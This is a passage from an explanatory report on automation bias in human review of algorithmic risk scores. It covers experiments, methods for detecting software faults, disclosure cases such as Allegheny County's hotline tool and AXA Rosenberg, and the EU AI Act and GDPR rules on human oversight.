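An office can also make people think before they see a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this by asking 199 online participants to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table combines those three versions and shows how well people identified the ingredient.

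| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion after a choice, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right when the AI was right (calculated) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The delay raised the catch rate from 36% to 52%, but it seems to have made people reject more correct suggestions too. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe the experiment as reducing reliance on correct advice. The third row is approximate because it is calculated from the rounded figures in the other rows. The two effects cancelled out because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong, participants would have been right about 69% of the time with immediate suggestions and 65% with delayed ones. By these figures, the delay improves accuracy only if more than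 about a fifth of suggestions are wrong. With fewer errors, it could still be worthwhile if missing an error is much worse than rejecting good advice.

The three ways of delaying the suggestion did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. Stating how confident the AI was when it was unsure had no detectable benefit either. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants did best with the versions they least liked and trusted, so a staff survey would be a poor way to choose between screen designs.

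Reviewers' judgements may also become less independent over time, even when they make them before seeing the score. In the third apartment experiment, people priced all the apartments before they knew there was a model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. But in a pilot, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to price the apartments one at a time and, after each estimate, showed them the model's price for that apartment. People who saw the simple formula soon gave first estimates close to the model's price, which they had not yet seen. Dana could learn to anticipate the score in the same way, and her provisional decision would then repeat the model's mistakes.

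The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested nudges on physicians, though only with written cases. Its reliability cues raised the physicians' average scores. But the chatbot's advice contained errors in half of the cases, so physicians could have improved by relying less on all of its advice. The average therefore can't show whether the cues helped them tell good advice from bad.

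### Practice on known errors

Telling people that a system can fail has less effect than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that reported faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail during training, when it missed two of ten faults.

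In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised. When the aid missed another fault later in the same session, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice in time. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from practice. Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

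Practice on missed faults did not help with wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed a fault at the end, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who ordered it had looked at every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong. This fits Skitka's second explanation, that people notice contrary information but give it too little weight. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which students who practised on wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more while the aid was silent.

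An office should therefore let staff practise on both scores that are too low and scores that are too high. The drawback is mainly the extra time staff then spend checking. Students who had practised on missed faults looked up about a third more readings while the aid reported nothing wrong. Such checks can find a fault the aid has missed, but they usually turn up nothing.

General instruction seems to achieve less. Planted errors lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan despite their training in AI. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias in experts or beginners. The spacecraft experiment is consistent with this, since practice reduced one kind of error but left the other as common as before.

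Nobody knows how long the benefit lasts when errors are rare. The second missed fault came only three faults after the first, whereas a caseworker whose tool is wrong 5% of the time would handle about twenty calls between wrong recommendations. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether they had seen it fail before, and found that failures had comparatively strong effects. Occasional practice errors are therefore a sensible way to keep staff alert, but a laboratory session can't show whether staff need them weekly or once a year.

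### Workload and accountability

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that people check an aid less when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not overcome this. Any measure that asks reviewers to look at more records therefore depends on their having time. If Dana handles a dozen calls per shift and each file takes four minutes to read, she needs 48 minutes for reading. If she has to find those minutes between calls, she will probably stop opening files on busy days, when clerks may also make more mistakes.

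Incentives can make people more willing to spend time checking. In one of the maze experiments, 114 participants earned a bonus of one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents, although drawing the route on the maze had a larger effect. An office that needs reviewers doesn't already know the right answer for every case, so it couldn't pay such a bonus on all of them.

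Accountability is a more practical incentive. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias, but the effect probably depends on what people have to answer for. A caseworker who must explain herself only when an override goes wrong can protect herself by following the score, whereas having to name the record she checked for every decision gives her a reason to open the file. This is an inference from the evidence on fear of blame, and an office would have to test it on its own staff.

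### Approval for overrides

Some organisations require a supervisor's approval before a reviewer can depart from a recommendation. This makes overriding more work and allows the supervisor to refuse, but it does not in itself help the reviewer recognise an error.

The Allegheny hotline required approval to screen out flagged cases, but De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that workers still screened out about a third of them. We can't tell from the data how many overrides the rule prevented, because the flag and the approval requirement always came together. To find out, the county would have to show the same flag in all such cases and require approval in a random half.

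A rule like this can improve decisions overall while reducing the number of errors that reviewers catch. In the earlier example of a thousand cases, reviewers caught 30 errors and overturned 190 right recommendations, which left 210 wrong decisions. Suppose they find asking tiresome and give up a random half of their overrides. They would then catch 15 errors and overturn 95 right recommendations, leaving 130 wrong decisions. The total falls because most of the overrides were mistaken, but the families in the 15 cases that are no longer corrected are worse off.

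A careful supervisor could do more. If reviewers still proposed all 220 overrides, and the supervisor approved 27 of the 30 good ones and only 19 of the 190 bad ones, 42 decisions would be wrong, compared with 50 if the score were used alone. But the supervisor would have to reject nine in ten of the bad overrides, and checking all 220 requests at five minutes each would take more than 18 hours. A supervisor who looks at the score first may also defer to it, since automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

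It therefore makes sense to require approval only where a needless override does the most harm, as the Allegheny hotline did.

### A design for the housing office

Suppose the housing office has twelve caseworkers who each take a dozen calls in an eight-hour shift. The head of the office wants them to catch faults that the files would reveal, such as missing shelter stays.

After each call, Dana reads the family's file and enters a provisional decision, along with the record that mattered most to it. The screen shows the score, the recommendation and the three inputs only after she has done this. Where software can compare the inputs with the records, it warns her if they disagree. Dana still has to check the inputs against written notes and what the caller told her. She can add a visit without approval, but needs it to cancel one that the screen recommends. Her supervisor reads the file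 before looking at the score.

If this adds four minutes to a call that took forty, the office needs about thirteen caseworkers to do the work of twelve. The office also sets aside half a day every few months for practice on some scores that are too low and some that are too high, though the interval is a guess.

To measure the catch rate, the office plants errors. For a margin of ten percentage points either way, at the usual 95% confidence level, the number it needs is

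n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / 0.10²

where c is the catch rate it expects.

| Expected catch rate | Planted errors needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97 |
| 60% | 93 |
| 80% | 62 |
| 90% | 35 |

Because the office doesn't know the rate in advance, it should plan for 97. It should also measure the two directions separately, since people who notice one kind of error may miss the other. If each caseworker gets nine lowered scores and nine raised scores, there will be 108 of each kind, or 216 in all. If one call in twenty contains a planted error, the office will need 4,320 calls, or thirty working days.

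The manager plants an error only if the file contradicts it and it changes the recommendation. A supervisor who has the correct score reviews each of these cases before the office sends a leaflet or books a visit. Staff know they are tested but not when, so they may be somewhat more alert than usual. Nine errors of one kind are far too few to rank caseworkers, because an individual's catch rate would have a margin of error of about 33 percentage points. The overall estimate describes only the current twelve caseworkers, and a new one might do much better or worse.

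The office needs a more precise figure for the false override rate, because small changes in it affect many cases. If the rate is about 20%, estimating it to within three percentage points requires 683 correct recommendations. These can come from ordinary calls in which a recalculation confirms the score. A second reviewer, who does not see the score, then reads the 137 or so cases that caseworkers overrode and counts the overrides that had a good reason based on information the model could not have had.

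The office can use the same six weeks to test whether caseworkers should make a provisional decision before seeing the score. On a random half of shifts, the screen shows the score immediately. With 108 planted errors under each arrangement, the catch rates would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before the office could be fairly confident that the order mattered. If the difference is smaller but caseworkers overturn noticeably more correct recommendations when they decide first, the office should show the score immediately and have caseworkers spend the saved time reading files.

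## How faults are found and whether organisations disclose them

The housing office could plant errors to measure how often its caseworkers resist a wrong score, but this would not uncover the broken shelter query. To find it, an analyst has to examine the software's inputs and scores over many cases. Most of the checks needed are simple. Allegheny County ran one before it launched its hotline tool, but the tool still gave workers wrong scores for two and a half years.

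### Recalculating scores from stored records

The most direct check is to calculate each score again. For every call, the housing office would have to save the software's inputs, the score on the screen, the time and the version of the code. An analyst would then run the saved inputs through code that somebody else wrote from the published formula. Any difference points to a wrong weight or formula, as in OxRec.

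California's prison department does something similar with its Static Risk Assessment, which predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), the prison department and the University of California, Irvine, run the algorithm separately before the department updates its scoring program.

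A check like this would miss the failed shelter query, because the software saved the Marshes' shelter stays as zero and the second calculation would produce the same wrong score of 12. The analyst also has to fetch the inputs again from the shelter's own records. She should do this soon after the call. Records change for ordinary reasons, and after a few months she may not be able to tell an update from a fault.

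Before the launch, researchers scored the same people in Allegheny County's data warehouse and in their own research environment to confirm that the warehouse was running the model correctly, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). But they used historical cases, whose records were complete. During a real call, new information sits in temporary tables until staff finish entering it, and programmers had written some of the inputs to search the final tables. Those searches would find nothing during a live call, even though both calculations would find the record in an old case. This probably explains at least some of the zeros.

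A trial on live calls could have exposed the problem. The county could have run the tool for a few weeks without showing anyone the scores, then recalculated them once the records were complete. It would not have needed many cases. Only about 22% of scores in the first seventeen months were exactly right, so three referrals picked at random would have had a 99% chance of including a mismatch. If a fault affects a share p of cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains at least one of them is

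1 − (1 − p)^n

An analyst needs a random sample of 29 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected by a fault that occurs in one case in ten, and 299 cases if the fault occurs in one in a hundred.

A computer can recalculate every case, so sampling matters mainly when a person has to read the original file. The county found its calculations slow. It needed almost two weeks of continuous computing to build a research data set from about six years of referrals, but at that speed one day's referrals would take about nine minutes.

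Tracing a mismatch to its cause was harder. The original design called for about 1,000 inputs, each with its own script, although many were nearly identical. When staff found a mistake in one script, they had to look for it in all the others and correct each separately. The software also saved too few of the intermediate steps between the source records and the final inputs, so investigating a possible error took a long time.

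### Watching for zeros and other shifts

De-Arteaga and colleagues took the six yes-or-no inputs with the most mismatches and compared how often the live query had returned zero with how often the recalculated value was zero. The housing office could also monitor its inputs without recalculating them, by comparing each day's share of zeros with the share in the data used to build the model. Last month's share would be a poor baseline because the fault may already have been present then.

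If the shelter query fails completely, the share of families with no recorded stay jumps from 70% to 100%. Twenty such families in a row would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the analyst could suspect a fault the same morning. A partial failure is harder to see. If the query fails on one call in five, the share rises only to 76%. With 144 calls a day, the daily share has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so one day at 76% would be unremarkable. Over ten days the standard deviation falls to about 1.2 points, and a rise of 6 points would stand out.

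The Allegheny tool used more than a hundred inputs, and an office monitoring that many has to set its alarms carefully. If an alarm sounds whenever a daily check finds an input more than three standard deviations from its usual value, a hundred unrelated inputs with no faults will cause a false alarm about every four days. At two standard deviations, there would be four or five false alarms a day, and analysts would soon stop investigating them.

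A genuine shift can also come from changes in the data rather than broken code. In Allegheny, health services changed how they defined and grouped behavioural health diagnoses, which made some inputs much more or less common than in the data used to build the model. The weights could then stop fitting the inputs even if the queries worked correctly. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that they dropped most of these inputs from the second version. The county had originally relied on analysts to notice such changes, and it was still building automatic alerts in April 2019.

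Software should also record a failed query as a blank, not as zero shelter stays. The program could then withhold the score, and Dana would know immediately that something was wrong.

### Test cases with known answers

The quickest way to find a fault in the formula is to enter invented people whose correct scores someone has worked out by hand. The tester should choose cases on both sides of every rule, such as prisoners who had served five months and seven months for OxRec, or families just above and below the threshold of 16 for the housing office. The office should repeat all the tests after every change to the software, since correcting one fault can uncover another.

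California's parole agents use software that recommends how severely to respond to a violation. The prison department tests whether the recorded charges and the person's risk scores lead to the right response level. This is a sensible test of the rules, but it would not detect a wrong risk score from another system.

Typing inputs into the model also bypasses the queries that normally fetch them. The housing office could instead add an invented family with two shelter stays to the shelter's own database and place a test call about them every morning. If the score is not 19, either the query or the formula has failed. Staff would have to mark the family clearly so that nobody sends them a visitor or includes them in the city's statistics.

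Answers to an interview can depend on who asks the questions. California plans prisoners' rehabilitation using COMPAS, which relies on a 74-question interview, so the state's corrections department checks whether different staff get the same result for the same person. It also compares COMPAS with the Static Risk Assessment as a "second opinion". Disagreement between the two is weak evidence of a fault, because COMPAS assesses needs from an interview and the Static Risk Assessment predicts arrests from a criminal record. For example, a person with a short record may still need treatment for addiction.

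### Reports and overrides from staff

In a survey during the first months of Allegheny's tool, nearly three-quarters of the workers who answered said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. The published percentages suggest that only about 18 people answered. When a score looked wrong, workers told a supervisor, looked at other data or contacted the technology staff. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services writes that it corrected two early problems with identification numbers in November 2016, but the queries went on returning zeros for more than two years.

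Such reports are hard to use because they mix faults with disagreements about the forecast. Some workers distrusted the score because it could not reflect a family's improvement. An analyst can separate the two by recalculating every score that staff report. If the result matches the score on the screen, the worker disagrees with the model, and if it doesn't, there may be a fault. The county later let workers report surprising scores from within the tool.

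Overrides can provide the same kind of warning. Californian parole agents who depart from the recommended response must name "stabilizing" or "destabilizing" factors. The department uses a report on these departures to monitor adherence to the tool and identify trends. Managers who use the report only to see which agents disobey could miss evidence about the tool itself. An analyst should also sort the overrides by date and by input to look for sudden runs of them.

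Some failures arise from how staff use the software, even when it works properly. In late 2017, short-staffed Allegheny County workers began sorting calls into piles by apparent seriousness before running the tool. A week or two later, some calls in the "not serious" pile turned out to have high scores. Frontline managers did not report the problem, and the county admits that it was lucky to catch it. Recalculating the scores would not have helped, because they were only late. The county now tracks how long each call waits for a score and a decision.

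### What Allegheny County disclosed, and to whom

De-Arteaga and colleagues say only that the fault was discovered some time after the tool's launch. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services discussed it in general terms in April 2019, about two months after the wrong scores had stopped. The department wrote that its first quality checks had not been sufficient and that searches for some inputs had used the wrong tables. It presented these as technical lessons and did not state how many wrong scores workers had seen or how many flags had failed to appear.

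The county and its developers were more precise about another mistake. They had overstated the accuracy of the tool's first version because they had sometimes put one sibling's records in the data used to build the model and another's in the data used to test it. Vaithianathan and colleagues give the original figures, 76.9% to 78.3%, and explain why they were too high. The county's document gives a corrected figure of 70%. The error affected what the public believed about the tool but did not change any family's score.

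The 2020 paper described the fault much more clearly, and the 2022 paper added counts of missing and wrong flags. The county made both papers possible by sharing its data. The Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reports that the county also confirmed to reporters in April 2022 that the tool had sometimes shown wrong scores for more than two years. The county published a reply in May 2022 that called several points in the article inaccurate, according to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an older web page by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The department does not mention the fault on its current page about the tool.

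There is no sign that the county told the affected families. The families could hardly have found out themselves, because the county does not let them or their lawyers see the scores. Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents in Pittsburgh, told the Associated Press that the county had resisted even when a judge demanded a family's score. Erin Dalton, who directs the county's Department of Human Services, fears that sharing scores would discourage parents from seeking help. In Colorado, officials in Douglas County said they would share scores on request, and a manager in Larimer County called it unethical not to share them.

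A letter would have helped some families more than others. The 41 families with a wrongly displayed flag might have wanted to know that it had contributed to an investigation. For a child whose score was too low, the useful step was to look at the case again. The county's data suggest that about 450 referrals in the first seventeen months should have been flagged but were neither flagged nor investigated. Staff could have recalculated those scores and reviewed the calls, although some families would have moved or come to the county's attention again by then. The county's 2019 account does not mention such a review.

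### Other organisations that gave wrong results

Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, sent lenders wrong credit scores for about three weeks in 2022 because of a coding error in an old system. In a statement on 2 August, it said that fewer than 300,000 people had scores that shifted by 25 points or more, and that a shift would not necessarily change a lending decision. The Wall Street Journal reported that Equifax had begun telling lenders about the error in May. Lenders could therefore reconsider applications months before most applicants had reason to ask them to.

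QRISK2 estimates a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and English doctors used it when deciding whether to offer statins. In May 2016 the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, announced that the QRISK2 calculator in SystmOne, TPP's widely used record system, could give wrong results. Reports at the time dated the error to 2009. The fault was in TPP's software, not the published formula. The MHRA said it had informed doctors, who would contact any patient needing further action. This was more useful than a general announcement because a doctor could recalculate the risk and discuss treatment.

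The US Bureau of Prisons uses PATTERN to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Those in a low enough risk category can use credits from prison programmes towards earlier release. The First Step Act, which created the tool, requires annual reviews. Researchers working for the National Institute of Justice found scoring errors in the version introduced in 2020, and the institute published their reviews in 2021. NPR reported in January 2022 that about 14,000 people had been put in the wrong risk category.

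AXA Rosenberg, an investment manager, hid a coding error. According to a 2011 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, the error was introduced in April 2007 and disabled part of the model that controlled risk in clients' portfolios. An employee noticed it in June 2009 and told senior managers. A senior official told staff to keep quiet and did not have the error fixed immediately. When clients asked about poor results, the firm blamed market volatility. It corrected the model that autumn but did not tell the SEC until March 2010, after learning that examiners were coming. It told clients in April.

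| System | What failed | How long | Who found it | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | Live queries returned zeros | August 2016 to February 2019 | The county | Public: in general terms in 2019, more fully in 2020; no known notice to families |
| OxRec | Swapped formulas, a wrong weight and a wrong rule | From 2018; swap repaired in autumn 2025 | Dutch inspectorate | Probation heads in July 2025; public in February 2026 |
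| Equifax | Coding error in an old system | 17 March to 6 April 2022 | Apparently Equifax | Lenders from May 2022; public in August |
| QRISK2 in SystmOne | Supplier's version of the calculator | Reportedly 2009 to 2016 | Unclear | Doctors and public in May 2016 |
| PATTERN | Scoring errors | From 2020 until a corrected version in 2022 | Reviewers for the National Institute of Justice | Public in 2021 |
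| AXA Rosenberg | Coding error in risk control | April 2007 to autumn 2009 | An employee | Managers in June 2009; SEC in March 2010; clients in April 2010 |

Outsiders found two of the faults during formal reviews, and an impending examination prompted AXA Rosenberg's disclosure. Organisations often told their professional users before the people they had scored. This order can be reasonable, because a doctor or lender can stop using a wrong number the same day. It is harder to defend if the organisation never tells the people affected, or waits until they can no longer challenge the decision.

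### Listing a system before disclosing its faults

People cannot ask whether a score was wrong if they don't know it exists. California has tried to address this with a law that requires an annual inventory of high-risk automated systems in state agencies. The law defines these as systems that assist or replace human discretion in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on housing, education, jobs or criminal justice.

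The California Department of Technology's first inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), listed no systems. The department had contacted 204 agencies, and 198 replied, including the prison department and the Employment Development Department, which handles unemployment benefits. Stocktonia (2026), a Californian news site, notes that the news organisation CalMatters had found the empty inventory surprising. The prison department had reported using software to predict behaviour after release, and in late 2020 the employment department's fraud detection had paused benefits for 600,000 people.

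The 2026 inventory lists six systems in use, one in development and one that a state university had abandoned. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) reported the change from zero to six. But according to Stocktonia, agencies had been using some of the systems, including COMPAS, for several years. The definition of high risk was the same in both years, so most of the increase seems to have come from agencies changing their answers rather than adopting new software.

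The inventory may still be incomplete because each agency decides for itself whether a system meets the definition. The California Department of Technology interviewed agencies that reported a high-risk system, and six of them then withdrew their reports with the department's agreement. The department does not describe similar interviews with agencies that reported nothing, so the interviews were unlikely to add missing systems. The department could look for these by comparing agencies' answers with their software contracts. The law also covers only state bodies, so the inventory would not include a child welfare hotline run by a county or Roseville's number plate cameras.

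For the systems it does list, the inventory describes the decision, the data and the safeguards, but it has no field for faults. The employment department says it assesses its fraud software using measures such as false positives, but gives no figures. It also says it would analyse and correct any bias it detected, but does not say whether it has ever detected any. The most candid entry is for Turnitin's detector of AI-written essays. In it, the state university system acknowledges that outside studies have found false positives, especially for simple, formulaic essays and essays by non-native English speakers. These are known weaknesses of such detectors, not faults the university discovered in its own system.

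Appeals may not expose faults. A prisoner who disputes an automated Static Risk Assessment score has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal history, because the prison department cannot change the score. The county could correct a wrongly recorded conviction, but it would have no control over how the program weighted that conviction.

It would be easy to design an additional field that lists each fault the agency has found, with the dates, the number of scores affected, the number of recommendations that changed, and whom the agency told. An agency that writes "none found" should also describe its latest test, since an agency that has never recalculated a score can write the same thing.

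### Reasons to disclose and reasons to keep quiet

An organisation that admits a fault may have to reopen old decisions, pay compensation and answer hostile questions. Its staff may also lose faith in a tool that is still useful after the repair. If the organisation stays silent and nobody else notices the fault, it avoids all of this, while the people affected are left with the wrong decisions. A supplier that admits a fault also risks other customers demanding repairs or cancelling their contracts.

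Disclosure also matters to a supplier's other customers, because when a calculator is wrong, doctors in every practice with the same software need to know. Staff who know about a fault can compensate until it is repaired, and outside researchers can measure the damage, as they did in Allegheny. An organisation that discloses its own fault can also explain how large it is before a journalist or regulator does.

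Penalties can deter firms from concealing faults, but they have to be large. AXA Rosenberg paid clients about $217 million for their losses, plus a $25 million penalty. If prompt disclosure had cost the full $217 million and discovery after concealment $242 million, a firm considering only these sums would expect to save money by keeping quiet unless the chance of discovery was above about 90%. Concealment was worse for the firm than this calculation suggests, because an immediate repair would have stopped the losses from growing and the scandal drove clients away. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's founder, also paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. Personal penalties matter because the person who decides to conceal a fault rarely pays the company's fine.

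Public agencies face different pressures because they seldom lose customers. A family in Pittsburgh, for example, can't choose another child welfare hotline. Allegheny County had promised openness from the beginning and hired outside evaluators, which made it easier for researchers to learn about the fault. An agency that bought a secret model and signed a confidentiality clause would have found it harder to be as open.

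### Duties to report

Existing duties to disclose faults depend more on what the software is used for than on the kind of fault. American investment advisers must be honest with clients about anything that materially affects their money, and the SEC relied on this principle against AXA Rosenberg. In Britain, software that calculates a patient's risk can count as a medical device, in which case a regulator oversees it, receives incident reports and can issue warnings. American lenders that refuse credit because of a score must tell the applicant the score. The applicant can then question it, but the score alone gives them no reason to suspect a coding error.

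The EU's AI Act will add a broader reporting duty for high-risk systems, but its rules for these systems have not yet taken effect. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. They generally have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, and less time for deaths and the most widespread or disruptive incidents. An organisation using such a system must inform both the provider and the authority if it discovers a serious incident.

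Many scoring faults may fall outside this duty. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A wrong score that contributes to an unlawful detention could qualify. It is much less clear whether a fault qualifies if it moves thousands of probabilities by five points and nobody can show what happened as a result. The Dutch state secretary believes that nobody can reconstruct the effect of OxRec's errors, and an organisation with a similar belief might conclude in good faith that it has no incident to report.

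A separate article requires providers to correct a high-risk system that does not meet the Act's requirements and to inform the organisations using it. This duty is better suited to a fault whose effects nobody has yet measured. Neither duty requires that each person with a wrong score be told. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but an explanation written before anyone discovers the fault will present the wrong score as correct. A simple addition would be a duty to recalculate the affected scores and contact everyone whose recommendation would have changed.

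### Faults that nobody can count

De-Arteaga and colleagues write that technical problems like Allegheny's are not uncommon, but that organisations are rarely open about them. They give no figures for either claim. The first is plausible, given the similar mistakes described above in finance, medicine, prisons and child welfare. The second may reflect what the researchers have seen in their work with public agencies, but outsiders can't check it by searching for faults that organisations have kept secret. The researchers also depended on the county for their data and thanked its staff as collaborators, so their praise for its openness isn't independent. The county did disclose more than it had to, but mainly to researchers and the public, not to the families.

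The number of publicly known faults is

N × d × s

where N is the number of faults that exist, d the share that somebody discovers, and s the share of discovered faults that become public. The table has six cases. There would be six if only six faults existed and organisations found and disclosed them all. There would also be six if 600 existed, organisations found a tenth of them, and a tenth of those became public.

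The known cases are probably also unusual. Faults become public more often when a law requires a review, when a regulator is about to visit, or when the software serves thousands of customers. If a city office finds a broken query after two days and fixes it that afternoon, nobody is likely to write about it. The long durations in the table and the share of faults found by outsiders therefore can't be taken as typical. A country with strict reporting rules may also appear to have worse software than one with none.

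Random inspections could give a better estimate. Suppose an inspectorate draws 30 systems at random from a complete inventory, recalculates a sample of scores from each, and finds faults in six. The estimated share of faulty systems is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 39%. This estimate is imprecise, but it doesn't rely on anyone's willingness to disclose faults. The inventory must be complete because inspectors can't draw a system that an agency has failed to list.

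Inspectors will also miss some faults. If two teams examine the same systems independently, the overlap between their findings indicates how many. Suppose one team finds eight faults, the other finds six, and four are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's eight, so its six are probably about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 12. Together the teams have found ten, so about two remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because the faults that are easy for one team to find are usually easy for the other.

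## Whether rules should rely on human review

Inspectors who recalculate scores could find faults that no caseworker would notice, but many laws rely on a person to review each case. None of the main European rules specifies how many wrong scores that person must catch.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, including many used in employment, credit and law enforcement. The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this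 for police and border control.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that only providers have a duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias, while the bias arises in the organisations that use the systems. The company that sells the housing office its software can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give Dana four more minutes to read each file. A different article requires the office to assign competent people to oversight.

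Awareness may not help much. Warnings were not enough for the engineering students with the spacecraft aid or for the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. A provider could therefore meet this part of Article 14 even if reviewers still accepted most wrong scores.

Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because a regulator who wants to prove automation bias often can't establish what the reviewer would have decided without it. This is a serious problem for errors in forecasting, but less so for faults in the score itself, since a regulator can recalculate a score or plant an error and see whether reviewers catch it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias.

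These duties have not started yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them for most stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, the change took effect on 27 July 2026. Systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could keep using an old scoring model indefinitely without complying with Article 14, provided it does not significantly change the design. If the Dutch probation service brings OxRec back before the December 2027 deadline and does not change its design, it may have until August 2030 to comply, twelve years after the tool was introduced.

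### The GDPR and the UK's test

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid these limits by having an employee approve every score without reading the file.

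In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated scores for banks that then decided whether to lend. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court feared a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the British law firm Bristows, adds that the court read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

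A person's formal power to say no is therefore not enough, but it is hard to tell how strongly she draws on a score. A loan officer who agrees with 95% of low scores may have reached the same conclusions from the applicants' debts, so a regulator would need to compare her decisions with ones she made without seeing the score, as in the Dane County trial.

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, in a separate bill from the one that delayed the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the bill would replace a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a compromise draft among member states had dropped the change. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the bill was still a proposal in spring 2026.

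The UK has loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The test concerns what the reviewer contributes to the decision rather than how often she is right, so someone who reads every file carefully and still misses most wrong scores could pass it.

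### Whether OxRec counts as AI

Article 14's protections apply only if the software meets the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which includes the ability to infer from inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions. OxRec combines thirteen answers using fixed weights, which its developers derived with Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s.

The Dutch inspectorate classified OxRec as an AI system because its developers had fitted its weights to Swedish prisoners' records. It decided that three other tools, which probation officers use to assess men convicted of sex offences, were not AI because people had devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), find this distinction unconvincing because the other three tools are also based on statistical research, and the Act's exception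 for rules written by people seems to be meant for simpler software, such as a program that filters a customer database.

Bijlsma and colleagues also see a case for excluding OxRec from the Act. In Cox regression, people choose the factors and how to combine them, and the computer only estimates the weights. A court could decide that this involves too little inference. The Commission's guidelines support a broader reading but don't bind the courts. Bijlsma and colleagues leave the question to the Court of Justice because both readings have drawbacks. A broad reading could bring much of the everyday statistics in schools, banks and hospitals under the Act, while a narrow one would exclude scores that affect whether someone goes to prison.

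The housing office's logistic regression is in the same position as OxRec. Yet a formula's complexity makes little difference to whether a reviewer can catch its errors. Probation officers would have found it just as hard to notice the swapped formulas if a committee had chosen the weights by hand. Some risk tools can be filled in on paper, and Bijlsma and colleagues point out that a paper form isn't a machine-based system. People make mistakes on paper too, as the Maryland sentencing worksheets show.

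If OxRec is an AI system, the probation service could lawfully use it only if officers review its scores. Bijlsma and colleagues note that without human involvement the tool would be a prohibited practice, and the Act's original prohibitions have applied since February 2025. However, nobody has measured how many wrong scores the officers catch.

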